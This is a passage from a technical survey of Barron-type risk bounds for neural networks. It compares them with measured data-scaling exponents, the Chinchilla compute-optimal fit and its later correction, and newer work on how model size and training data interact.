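Every step takes polynomial time. If the target is a network with m units and the inputs are normally distributed, the number of examples needed for an excess risk of ε is of order m·d³/ε, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the weights. That factor is 1 if the units' weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. It is 64 if the weight matrix's largest singular value is 1 and its smallest is 1/2.

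With constants of 1, the formula gives 1.6 million examples for 20 such units, 20 inputs and an excess risk of 0.1. Parameter counting, md·log(n)/n, gives about 43,000 for the same network. The guarantee for a provably efficient algorithm therefore requires about 37 times as many examples here, and this factor grows like d².

Janzamin and colleagues extend the guarantee to targets that are not networks, and the leading term in their bound is again of order C_f²/m. But their guarantee holds only if C_f is small enough. For mixtures of Gaussian bumps, the sum of each bump's weight times its sharpness must stay below a limit that shrinks as d and m grow and as the desired error falls. This condition excludes many targets to which Barron's theorem applies, although they describe their conditions as mild.

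It also explains why the method does not contradict the hardness of the cosine neuron, whose input distribution is known. For normally distributed inputs, the mean third derivative of a cosine is at most (2πγ)³·exp(−2π²γ²), whatever its phase. With d = 20 inputs and γ = 2√d, the exponential is e^(−1579), so the average over any sample of realistic size would be pure noise.

### Sampling the weights instead of optimising them

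McDonald and Barron give up on finding the best network and average many good ones. They fix the outer weights at V/m or −V/m and limit the absolute inner weights of each unit to a sum of 1. The weights are then drawn at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(−(β/2) · (sum of squared training errors)),

where β controls how strongly the sample influences the draw. (This β has nothing to do with the noise level above.) The prediction is the average output of the networks drawn.

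Sampling can get stuck, much as training can in a local minimum. The probability density has many separate peaks, and the standard technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves in small random steps, so it can stay near one peak for a very long time. Polynomial-time samplers exist for log-concave densities, whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere.

McDonald and Barron therefore introduce an auxiliary random number for every pair of a training example and a hidden unit. It equals the unit's weighted input for that example plus normally distributed noise. Once these numbers are fixed, weights that would give very different weighted inputs become unlikely, which adds downward curvature to the log density. If the noise variance is small enough, this outweighs all the upward curvature from the activation, and the density of the weights given the auxiliary numbers is log-concave. The sampler draws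 the auxiliary numbers first and then the weights, which McDonald and Barron call a log-concave coupling. The activation must have a bounded second derivative, which allows the squared ReLU but rules out the ReLU.

The auxiliary numbers must also have a log-concave density, which McDonald and Barron proved when

m·d ≥ A · (βn)².

The constant A is about 480 if V, the largest response and the bounds on the activation all equal 1.

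The risk rate comes from McDonald's thesis, which puts the weights on a grid. With about (n/log d)^(1/4) units and β = ((log d)/n)^(1/4), the extra risk compared with the best function in the class is of order ((log d)/n)^(1/4). McDonald and Barron could not prove fast sampling and this rate for the same estimator, because the risk proof needs a grid with fewer than n/m steps between 0 and 1, while the sampling proof needs more than n. Even without this conflict, the two sets of conditions would suit only unusual data, since a million examples with A = 1 would require about 300 million input variables.

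McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors*, apply the same idea to the greedy method. In each round, they draw a new unit at random, favouring units that correlate with the residuals, instead of searching for the best one, which is hard. With a million examples, residuals of at most 1 and an activation whose second derivative is at most 1, their proof for uniformly distributed weights requires more than 20 million inputs. A conjecture about variances, if true, would reduce this to 1,000.

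McDonald proved a risk rate with exponent 1/3 for the greedy version, again on a grid. The next table compares the rates for 20 inputs, with norms and constants set to 1.

| Estimator | Rate | Examples for a risk of 0.1 | Examples for a risk of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimiser | ((log d)/n)^(1/2) | 300 | 1,200 |
| Greedy sampling | ((log d)/n)^(1/3) | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| Joint sampling | ((log d)/n)^(1/4) | 30,000 | 480,000 |

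These are upper bounds, so the sampled networks may do better. For joint sampling with normally distributed noise, McDonald obtained faster rates by keeping β constant.

### How many more examples gradient descent may need

For a network with fewer units than examples and outer weights of order 1/m, McDonald and Barron know of no optimisation algorithm that provably finds the best fit in a number of steps polynomial in n and d. A sample requirement derived for the empirical risk minimiser may therefore be too low for a network trained by gradient descent. Theorists can calculate the difference only in special models.

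In a very wide network, with more units than examples and the usual scaling of the outer weights, gradient descent provably drives the training error towards zero, so Δ vanishes. But the inner weights hardly move from their random starting values, so the result is close to regression with a fixed kernel, which is a linear method. With 20 inputs, a linear method needs at least 203 times as much data to halve the worst-case excess risk over the ReLU variation space, instead of 3.65 times.

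Another example is a single neuron with d normally distributed inputs. In a result that Song and colleagues cite, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath worked out how many examples stochastic gradient descent needs to find the neuron's direction in one pass. The number depends on the activation's information exponent k, the degree of the first non-constant term when the activation is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. For k of 3 or more, it is of order d^(k−1), up to logarithms, although a number of order d is enough in principle to identify the direction. With 100 inputs, the first number is about 100 times the second for k = 3 and 10,000 times for k = 4.

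Neither factor carries over to other targets or to ordinary training, which passes over the data many times and updates all the weights. Gradient descent can also need fewer examples than the bound for the minimiser gives, because stopping early or favouring small weights can reduce the estimation error. A network trained in the usual way could therefore need more or fewer than the three million examples in the worked example.

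## Do the bounds predict how fast measured loss falls with more data?

An experimenter can check the exponent of a risk bound without knowing its constants. If the excess risk is A·n^(−α), plotting it against n on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α, whatever the value of A. The experimenter trains networks on samples of increasing size, measures this slope and compares it with the exponent in the bound. If the exponent depends on a property of the data, such as its dimension, the experimenter must estimate that property separately, because otherwise some value of it would fit almost any slope.

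The constant A shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, so the comparison leaves it out. The constants are also far too loose to be useful. In *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024) calculated a norm-based bound for networks they had trained. It was about ten million times the test error, but its slope was roughly right. No theorem guarantees that the slopes will match, because an error that starts far below the bound can fall more slowly than the bound for a very long time without exceeding it.

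Logarithmic factors change the slope slightly. Between a million and a billion examples, Barron's ((log n)/n)^(1/2) falls with an average exponent of 0.47 instead of 0.5. The unavoidable part of the loss, which is the Bayes risk for squared error, matters much more. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, stress that a power law describes only the range between an early plateau, where the model is making its best guess, and this floor. If the floor is 2 and the excess above it falls from 3 to 0.3 while the sample grows a thousandfold, the excess falls with an exponent of 1/3, but the total loss falls only from 5 to 2.3, an average exponent of 0.11.

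### Squared error and cross-entropy

Most Barron-type theorems concern squared error, but language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. Its lowest possible value is the entropy of the text, which measures the unpredictability that no model can remove.

For small errors, cross-entropy and squared error behave alike. If an event has a probability of 0.5 and the model predicts 0.4, the excess cross-entropy is 0.020. If the model predicts 0.45, the excess is 0.005. Halving the error cuts the excess to a quarter, as it would for squared error, so the exponents for the two losses should agree.

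For rare events, squared error is a poor guide to cross-entropy. If the true probability is 0.01 and the model lowers its estimate from 10^(−6) to 10^(−8), the squared error hardly changes, but the excess cross-entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.13. Zhao and Ren prove that the excess cross-entropy is at most the squared error of the probabilities divided by δ, provided the model never gives any token a probability below δ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, δ is at most 1/50,000, so this bound is at least 50,000 times the squared error. For two classes, however, E and Wojtowytsch prove a bound for a logarithmic loss with the usual 1/m and n^(−1/2) terms, multiplied by a squared logarithm of the width.

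### Tests on synthetic targets

The most direct check of the exponent 1/2 is E, Ma and Wu's experiment with a single ReLU unit, whose norm is known. The measured exponents were about twice the guaranteed value. Wojtowytsch and E's simulations tracked the risk over training time rather than sample size, so they do not test the exponent.

García and Petersen (2024), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, varied the sample size n. Their theory covers classifiers whose decision boundary is a Barron function, and assumes that the share of inputs within a distance t of the boundary is at most of order t^γ. A network with N units makes errors in a strip of width about N^(−1/2) along the boundary, which contains a share of inputs of order at most N^(−γ/2). Balancing this against N/n gives an error of order n^(−γ/(2+γ)), up to a logarithm.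 The exponent γ/(2+γ) does not depend on the Barron constant. It is 1/3 for γ = 1 and approaches 1 as γ grows, when inputs near the boundary become very rare.

They labelled points with 3 or 50 coordinates by whether the points lay inside a sphere, and also used 784-pixel images of handwritten zeros and ones. To control γ, they randomly deleted points near the boundary. They trained on up to about 120,000 points or 8,624 images, set network widths according to the theory, and averaged results over at least 57 runs.

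The loss fell faster with a larger γ, as the theory implies, but the measured rates match the theorem less well. While the number of images grew 35-fold, the loss fell nearly 100-fold for γ = 5 and about 10-fold for γ = 0.1. These are exponents of a little over 1 and about 0.65, but the theorem gives 0.71 and 0.05. García and Petersen regard the simulations as support for their result. The simulations do support the predicted ordering, but for small γ the guaranteed exponent is a poor forecast of the measured one.

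Jacot and colleagues built target functions from two steps, the first mapping 15 inputs to 3 numbers and the second mapping those 3 numbers to 20 outputs. In one experiment the second step had only two derivatives. A method that ignored the two-step structure would have to learn a rough function of 15 inputs, for which Stone's exponent is 0.21. With more data, the error of deep networks fell faster than that of kernel methods or networks with one hidden layer, and the slope depended on which step was harder to learn.

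### Intrinsic dimension

Nobody knows the Barron constant of the function that maps a text to its next token, so tests on real data use the data's intrinsic dimension instead. This is the number of coordinates needed to describe the points in the data set. For example, a set of photographs that differ only in the angle of the camera has intrinsic dimension one, even though each photograph has thousands of pixels. In the formulas that follow, d is the intrinsic dimension, not the number of inputs.

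Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, used it to explain how loss falls with the number of parameters P. Cutting the data into cells of side h takes about h^(−d) cells. A ReLU network is linear within each cell, so for a smooth target its error there is of order h² and its squared error of order h⁴. If the number of cells is proportional to P, the loss is of order

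P^(−4/d).

For a target that only has a bounded slope, a constant in each cell gives P^(−2/d).

They measured d for the activations in the last hidden layer of trained networks. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds 2 for a share 2^(−d) of the points, which is a quarter for d = 2 and about one in a thousand for d = 10.

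In their controlled tests, networks learned to match a randomly initialised target network that read 2 to 19 inputs, using unlimited fresh data. Four divided by the measured exponent was close to the measured d. When the target was a sum of two functions on separate inputs, the component with the larger dimension determined the exponent, as their argument implies.

The fit was worse for text. The exponent for language models was about 0.076, which corresponds to d = 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured d above 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. They measured about 7 when they used only the tokens of one passage, and concluded that a single value of d may not describe text well.

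*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traces the scaling exponents for both data and model size to the intrinsic dimension of the data. The data exponent did not change when the classes in a task were merged into broader ones, which suggests that it depends much more on the inputs than on the labels.

### Havrilla and Liao's test on text

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved a risk bound for transformers, the architecture of language models, and tested its exponents on text. Their bound has the same two parts as Barron's. For a target with smoothness s on data of intrinsic dimension d, the excess risk is at most of order

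P^(−2s/d) + P/n,

up to logarithms. With plenty of data the first term gives a model-size exponent of 2s/d. Choosing P to balance the terms gives a data exponent of 2s/(2s + d), which is Stone's exponent with the intrinsic dimension in place of the number of inputs. Havrilla and Liao assume Lipschitz smoothness, s = 1, so the exponents are 2/d and 2/(2 + d).

They trained models with 125 million parameters on three corpora: web pages, SQL database code, and TinyStories, a collection of AI-written short stories. They varied the amount of data over three orders of magnitude. To estimate d, they took 32 final-layer token vectors from each document, mixed the documents, and applied a maximum-likelihood method based on distances to the 20 nearest neighbours.

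The measured data exponents ranged from 0.10 for the web pages to 0.15 for the simple stories. The predicted exponents had the same order and were within 0.02 of the measured ones, usually slightly too high. This is a success for a formula with no fitted parameter, but the test is less demanding than it looks because all three exponents lie within 0.05 of each other. An error of 0.02 also has a large effect on the amount of data needed, since halving the loss takes 1,024 times as much data at an exponent of 0.10 and about 320 times as much at 0.12.

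The estimate of d also depends on the model that supplies the vectors:

| What changed | Estimate of d | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, from 410 million to 12.8 billion parameters | 15.6 to 20.0 | 0.114 to 0.091 |
| Length of the token vectors, from 768 to 1,536 | 15.6 to 18.7 | 0.114 to 0.097 |
| Position in the text, from very early to about token 1,000 | 15.9 to 12.9 | 0.112 to 0.134 |

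Havrilla and Liao call these estimates fairly stable, but each change shifts the prediction by about as much as the reported error. Sharma and Kaplan's value of 90, from a model of similar size, would give an exponent of 0.02. They sampled one token per text, used a different estimator, and warned that the maximum-likelihood method probably underestimates the value.

The assumed smoothness s affects the predicted exponent as much as d does, because only the ratio s/d enters the formula. With d = 16, the exponent is 0.11 for s = 1 and 0.06 for s = 1/2. Nobody has measured s for text. Havrilla and Liao expect that a better estimate of s would improve their predictions, but while s can be chosen freely, a matching slope would be weak evidence about d.

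The theorem and the experiment differ in three ways. First, the theorem assumes noiseless responses and squared error, and Havrilla and Liao leave a bound for cross-entropy to future work. Second, they fitted their lines to the test loss without subtracting a floor, though the lines were nearly straight and a large floor would have bent them. Third, the theorem requires the network to grow with the sample, by a factor of about 460 for a thousandfold increase in data if d = 16, but the experiment used 125 million parameters throughout. For a network of fixed size, the estimation term P/n has an exponent of 1.

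For model size, Havrilla and Liao used two published model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. They write that their predictions were below the measured exponents, but in their figures for GPT-2 the measured exponent is 0.076 and the prediction, from a d of 15.6, is higher at 0.13. The causes they suggest for the mismatch, undertrained large models and the unpredictable part of text, would also make the measured exponent too low.

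The bound implies that the data exponent is smaller than the model-size exponent, which can be checked without estimating d. If the model-size exponent is a, balancing P^(−a) against P/n gives a data exponent of a/(1 + a). For Barron's theorem, a = 1 gives 1/2. For GPT-2, a = 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.070, but the measured one is 0.095, which is larger than both. Sharma and Kaplan had noticed that data exponents are slightly larger than model-size exponents in almost all published cases, contrary to the classical expectation. The Chinchilla models are an exception, with 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data.

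### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

A newer theory, presented in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), starts from two measurable properties of a corpus instead of smoothness or intrinsic dimension. The first is that uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor like k^(−a) as the model sees k previous tokens. The second is that the correlation between tokens k positions apart falls like k^(−b).

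Estimating a correlation from n training tokens leaves random noise of order n^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect a dependence at distance k only if k^(−b) is larger than n^(−1/2), which means that k is at most about n^(1/(2b)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within this horizon, the remaining excess loss comes from the tokens beyond it and is of order

n^(−a/(2b)).

On TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured a = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. With these values, a hundred times as much data lengthens the horizon about 14-fold and reduces the excess loss by 57%. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, they got an exponent of 0.141 ± 0.025. They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch, and the loss curves matched these exponents within the uncertainty over most of the range.

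The theory also passed a harder test, predicting how the learning curves for different context lengths are related. Dividing the amount of data by k^(2b) and the loss by k^(−a) put all these curves on roughly a single line. Havrilla and Liao's theory does not imply this. Cagnetta and colleagues also found that the error within the horizon fell faster than the total loss, at least for distances of up to 12 tokens.

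The prediction depends partly on neural networks, because counting cannot measure the uncertainty for long contexts and they had to estimate a from the losses of well-trained models. Different architectures gave consistent values of a, however. Their horizons reached only a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the account holds for trillions of training tokens. They expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which cannot learn quickly within the horizon.

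For models trained on TinyStories, Havrilla and Liao measured an exponent of at most 0.15, while the curves of Cagnetta and colleagues fit 0.185. The choice of models, sample sizes and fitting method thus changes a measured exponent by more than the error either group reports for its theory.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the exponent to the data, but to rare patterns instead of distant tokens. If the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−c), a sample of size n contains roughly the n^(1/c) most common ones, and the rest leave an excess loss of order n^(−(c−1)/c). An exponent of 0.15 requires c = 1.18. Lin and colleagues' linear model has the same formula for data, with c describing the variances of the features. Nobody has an independent list of the patterns in a language, so c is hard to measure in advance.

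### Is there one exponent for every corpus?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent does not depend on the corpus, which affects only the coefficient. A language model turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, so when the correct distribution is sharply peaked, the gradients shrink as the model approaches it. The excess loss then falls as the −1/3 power of training time. Large models usually see each token only once, so training time is proportional to the amount of data, and the excess loss also falls as the −1/3 power of the amount of data.

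With the exponent fixed at 1/3, their formula fitted the published losses of the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families well. They left out the Chinchilla runs with the least data, which did not follow the formula. In their position paper, they say the hypothesis needs more verification.

The exponents near 1/3 and those between 0.10 and 0.19 do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments differ. Liu and Gore fit a loss floor and study models that see fresh data at every step. Cagnetta and colleagues study limited corpora, using models large enough and trained long enough that only the amount of data matters. In that setting, the difference between 0.185 and 0.141 is evidence that the exponent depends on the corpus, although the uncertainty ranges nearly touch.

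| Account | What sets the data exponent | Exponent | Data multiplier to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barron | Nothing, if C_f is finite | 0.5 | 4 |
| Liu and Gore | The softmax function | 0.33 | 8 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | Decay of uncertainty and correlation | 0.185 | 42 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | Decay of uncertainty and correlation | 0.141 | 136 |
| Havrilla and Liao, d = 16 | Intrinsic dimension | 0.111 | 512 |

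### Why the measured exponents are below 1/2

Measured loss can fall like n^(−0.1) without contradicting Barron's theorem, which gives only an upper bound. Suppose the bound is ten million times the actual loss, as in the experiment by Jacot and colleagues. If the bound falls like n^(−1/2) and the loss like n^(−0.1), the ratio between them shrinks like n^(−0.4), so they would meet only after the sample had grown by a factor of about 10^17. Text could therefore have a finite but enormous Barron constant, and the exponent 1/2 would never appear in measurements.

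In Havrilla and Liao's account, the target is rougher than Barron's condition allows. With d = 16, Stone's formula gives an exponent of 1/2 only if the target has eight bounded derivatives, and they assume one. Their account keeps the split into approximation and estimation error and changes only the class of functions. Its weakness is that the value of d depends heavily on how it is measured.

Barron's theorem fixes the number of inputs, d, but if Cagnetta and colleagues are right, a language model uses more previous tokens as its training data grows. On TinyStories that number grows like n^0.57. Substituting this growth for d in Barron's ((d/n) log n)^(1/2) lowers the exponent from 0.5 to about 0.22, even if C_f stays the same, which it probably would not. The calculation is rough, but it shows that a dimension-free exponent need not hold when the dimension increases with the data. Of the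 explanations for slopes on small corpora, this one has the best support so far, because it also accounts for the learning curves at each context length.

Liu and Gore instead attribute the slope to optimisation. They describe training as limited by the number of steps and suggest that reusing data could lower the loss further once a corpus is large and diverse enough. If so, the curves for large models do not measure Barron's estimation error. Training for several passes over the same large corpus would help to test this. If the loss kept falling as it does with fresh text, the limit would be the number of steps, and if it levelled off early, the limit would be the amount of data.

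## Does the same split tell language-model developers how to divide compute?

A language-model developer usually has a fixed amount of compute to divide between a larger model and more training text. Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with P parameters and D training tokens needs about 6PD operations. With the same compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text.

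The formula that developers most often use for this choice comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the loss as

E + A/P^α + B/D^β.

The formula resembles a Barron-type bound, and Hoffmann and colleagues justified it with the same split. But Barron's estimation term grows with network size, while the data term in this formula does not contain P.

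### Where the formula comes from

The justification, in an appendix, compares three predictors of the next token. The first, f*, gives every token its true probability. The second, f_P, is the transformer with P parameters that has the lowest expected loss. The third, f̄, is the transformer that training delivers after one pass through D tokens. Writing R for the expected loss, the loss of f̄ is exactly

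R(f*) + [R(f_P) − R(f*)] + [R(f̄) − R(f_P)].

The first term is the Bayes risk, which for text is its entropy. The second is the approximation error. The third, which Hoffmann and colleagues call the stochastic approximation term, combines estimation error and optimisation error. These two errors are hard to separate when the model trains on the data in a single pass, because every token is new when the model reaches it and training ends when the text runs out.

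They justified the powers of P and D with two known rates. Earlier work by Siegel and Xu on networks with one hidden layer suggested that the approximation error falls like P^(−1/2). For the third, stochastic term, they used the convergence rate of stochastic gradient methods, which in the worst case is no better than D^(−1/2). This rate depends on the smoothness of the loss and not on the number of parameters, so they assumed that the third term depends only on D, which makes the formula additive.

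Neither rate applies directly to language models. The rate P^(−1/2) is for root-mean-square error, but cross-entropy behaves like squared error when errors are small, so the matching exponent would be 1. A transformer also isn't a network with one hidden layer. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, describe the analysis as informal and somewhat speculative. The form of the formula came from theory, but Hoffmann and colleagues got its numbers from training runs, and both exponents they measured were below 1/2.

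The fitted terms may not measure the errors they are named after. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, had already split the error of image classifiers and language models into similar parts. He then trained image classifiers of various sizes on labels produced by a small network, so that classifiers larger than that network had, in principle, no approximation error. The error stopped falling before the classifiers reached the size of that network. At least in that experiment, something other than approximation error limited the benefit of size.

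### The fit and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues published the fit

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/P^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce it. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published scatter plot, reading each loss from the colour of its point. Leaving out five outliers, they obtained

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/P^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

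Two mistakes explain most of the difference. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raised the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which, as they later confirmed, made the remaining improvements so small that the fitting program stopped too early.

Early stopping also made the uncertainty look far too small. The published interval for one key exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs.

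The five outliers had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain them. Barron's estimation term is largest when a network is this big relative to its data, but a training failure could also have raised their losses.

### Dividing a budget

Write Q for the product P·D that the developer can afford, so that D = Q/P. The loss above the floor E is then

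A/P^α + B·P^β/Q^β.

The first term falls with P and the second rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. Setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/P^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, a 1% increase in the model and a 1% increase in the data reduce the loss by the same amount. Solving for P gives

P = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · Q^(β/(α+β)),

and D is Q divided by this. The number of tokens per parameter grows like Q^((α−β)/(α+β)). As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) emphasises, α and β are nearly equal in practice, so the best ratio hardly changes with the budget.

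Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by comparing two large models, Gopher and Chinchilla, trained with about the same compute. The table gives the corrected formula's results for both models and for the best split of Gopher's compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
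| Best split of Gopher's P·D | 67 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.083 | 0.078 | 1.978 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Most of the loss is the floor, so the difference between 2.000 and 1.978 matters more than its size suggests. With the best split, a developer could reach Gopher's predicted loss using half of Gopher's compute. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla and Gopher were the only comparable runs at that scale.

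Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best split with two methods that looked for the best model at each compute budget without the three-term formula, and both gave roughly that ratio. Their published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected one implies about 20, so the apparent conflict between the methods came from the fitting error.

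Even with the best split, halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as many tokens, or 49 times as much compute.

### In Barron's bound, size costs examples

In the fitted law, a larger model trained on the same amount of text never has a higher loss, so the only drawback of size is the compute it uses. In Barron's bound, a larger network also has a larger estimation error. In the earlier worked example, the best width for a million examples was 300 units, even with unlimited compute.

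Putting Barron's bound under a compute budget shows how much the two differ. With P ≈ md parameters and the unspecified constants set to 1, the bound is

C²d/P + (P log n)/n,

where C is the limit on the Barron constant. Suppose the developer can afford a fixed product P·n. Doubling the network then quadruples the estimation term, because there are twice as many parameters and half as many examples. If the logarithm is treated as constant, the bound is smallest at

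P² = C²·d·n/(2 log n).

For the same n, the best P² is twice as large without a compute limit as with one. The limit therefore shrinks the best network by only about 30%, from 300 units to about 210. With or without the limit, the number of examples must grow roughly with the square of the number of parameters, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate.

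The estimation term does appear when training repeats the same data many times. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) add a term cP^γ/D^δ, where D counts only distinct examples, because the additive formula cannot represent overfitting. When both exponents equal 1, this is Barron's estimation term without the logarithm. With the added term, there is again a best model size for a fixed data set. When they trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 parameters, or about four per image. Larger networks did worse, even when compared by their lowest validation loss during training.

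Training with a single pass may hide the added error from a larger network, as in the linear model of Lin and colleagues, where the variance term stops growing with the number of parameters.

### When extra width costs only a logarithm

Jeon and Van Roy proved a bound in which increasing a network's size adds a small amount of statistical error. Their data come from a network with one hidden layer and infinitely many ReLU units. The inputs are d independent standard normal numbers, and the network's output determines the probability that a label is 1. The outer weights are random, and a number K controls how evenly they are spread. When K is small, most of the weight is on a few units.

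The learner uses networks with m units and does perfect Bayesian inference, which means weighting each such network by its prior probability and by how well it explains the data. The average excess cross-entropy over n examples is at most of order

K/m + (dK/n) · log(1 + m/K),

times a further logarithm in the second term. The first term is an approximation error, and it comes from Barron's sampling argument: draw m units from the source, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their outer weights.

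The second term is the amount of information needed to specify the drawn network, divided by the number of examples. It corresponds to (log K)/n in Barron's argument about a list of candidates, where K is the number of candidates rather than the K used here. Barron counts m separate units, but here heavily weighted units are drawn repeatedly, so m draws contain only about K·log(1 + m/K) different ones. If K is 100, a thousand draws contain about 240 different units and ten thousand draws about 460. Making the network ten times wider therefore only about doubles the estimation error, whereas in Barron's bound it would rise tenfold.

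Now suppose that compute is proportional to P·n, with P = dm. Apart from logarithms, the approximation term is proportional to 1/P and the estimation term to 1/n, so balancing them makes both P and n grow like the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found this near-equal growth, and Jeon and Van Roy proved it for their bound.

The result assumes that the data come from a source that suits the learner. Barron's estimation term, by contrast, has to cover any target with a small enough Barron constant, including targets without a few dominant units. Jeon and Van Roy minimise an upper bound, which they conjecture is tight up to logarithms. Their learner is idealised and cannot be run at scale, and extending the analysis to modern architectures remains open. The theorem shows that a Barron-type split can lead to near-equal growth, but it does not show that this is why language models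 follow that pattern.

### Do size and data act separately?

An additive law implies that a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount whether the developer has a little text or a lot. In mathematical terms, its mixed derivative is zero. This is the rate at which the benefit of extra parameters changes as the data grow:

∂²L/∂P∂D.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, provides the most direct test. It uses training runs from the published Farseer grid, which has 404 combinations of model size and token count, with up to 6.4 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens. It also uses its own grid of 134 combinations.

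They first estimated the derivatives without assuming any scaling law, by fitting a smooth surface through neighbouring runs. The mixed derivative was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative, so extra parameters helped more when there was more text. The effect was easy to miss because the first derivatives looked almost as they would under an additive law.

Videau and colleagues then added one exponent, k, to the formula:

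loss = E + (A/P^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1 this is the additive law. Differentiating with respect to P and then D gives a factor k(k − 1), which is negative for k between 0 and 1. The fits on the two grids gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. An older formula by Jared Kaplan and colleagues also had such an outer exponent, but tied it to the data exponent.

Under the average fitted values for Meta's grid, doubling a model from one to two billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by about 0.03 with a billion tokens and by about 0.11 with 100 billion. The additive fit to the same grid predicts a drop of about 0.09 in both cases.

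The extra exponent mattered most outside the range of the data. The table gives the average percentage error in the predicted loss for runs that Videau and colleagues left out of the fit.

| Held-out runs | Additive law | Skaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Farseer, more tokens | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Farseer, far beyond both | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Meta's grid, larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% |
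| Meta's grid, more tokens | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Meta's grid, far beyond both | 5.17% | 0.70% |

The fall from 5.17% to 0.70% is the most striking result, but it comes from only three runs. The extra exponent barely helped on the seven comparable Farseer runs or on the original Chinchilla data, where k was about 0.77. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in learning rates and batch sizes explain part of this variation between data sets. A poorly tuned grid might hide the interaction.

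Other runs support an interaction between model size and token count. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), the additive law fits poorly at extreme sizes and token counts, and the Skaling law better predicts a held-out model with 1.7 billion parameters. The interaction also appears when models reuse text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, tuning the number of passes and the weight decay each time. The loss gap between a small and a large text collection grew with model size, whereas the additive law implies a constant gap. When they predicted the largest collection from the smaller ones, a coupled formula reduced the typical error from 0.031 to 0.006.

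### The interaction in Barron's bound

Barron's bound is also a sum of two terms, but it isn't additive in this sense, because the estimation term contains both P and n. Its derivative with respect to P includes the cost (log n)/n for each extra parameter. This cost falls as n grows, so the mixed derivative is

−(log n − 1)/n²,

which is negative for any sample of three or more examples. The sign matches the one that Videau and colleagues measured. They do not make this comparison. It is an inference from the two formulas, and it treats a token as an example and an upper bound as if it were the loss itself.

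The matching sign is weak evidence for Barron's account, because any bound whose estimation error grows with the network and shrinks with the sample gives the same sign. The size of the interaction is a stricter test, and Barron's bound matches it poorly. The measured mixed derivative shrank roughly like P^(−1.1)·D^(−1.1), but in Barron's bound it does not depend on P and shrinks almost like n^(−2). With ten times as many parameters, the measured interaction is about 13 times weaker and Barron's is unchanged. In Jeon and Van Roy's bound, the interaction shrinks roughly like P^(−1)·n^(−2), which is close to the measurement for network size but not for data.

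The measurements also cannot show whether the interaction is statistical. A larger model may use each gradient step better when there are more steps, and this effect on the optimisation error would give the interaction the same sign. Separating optimisation error from statistical error would again take repeated passes over the same text.

### How much the choice of formula matters

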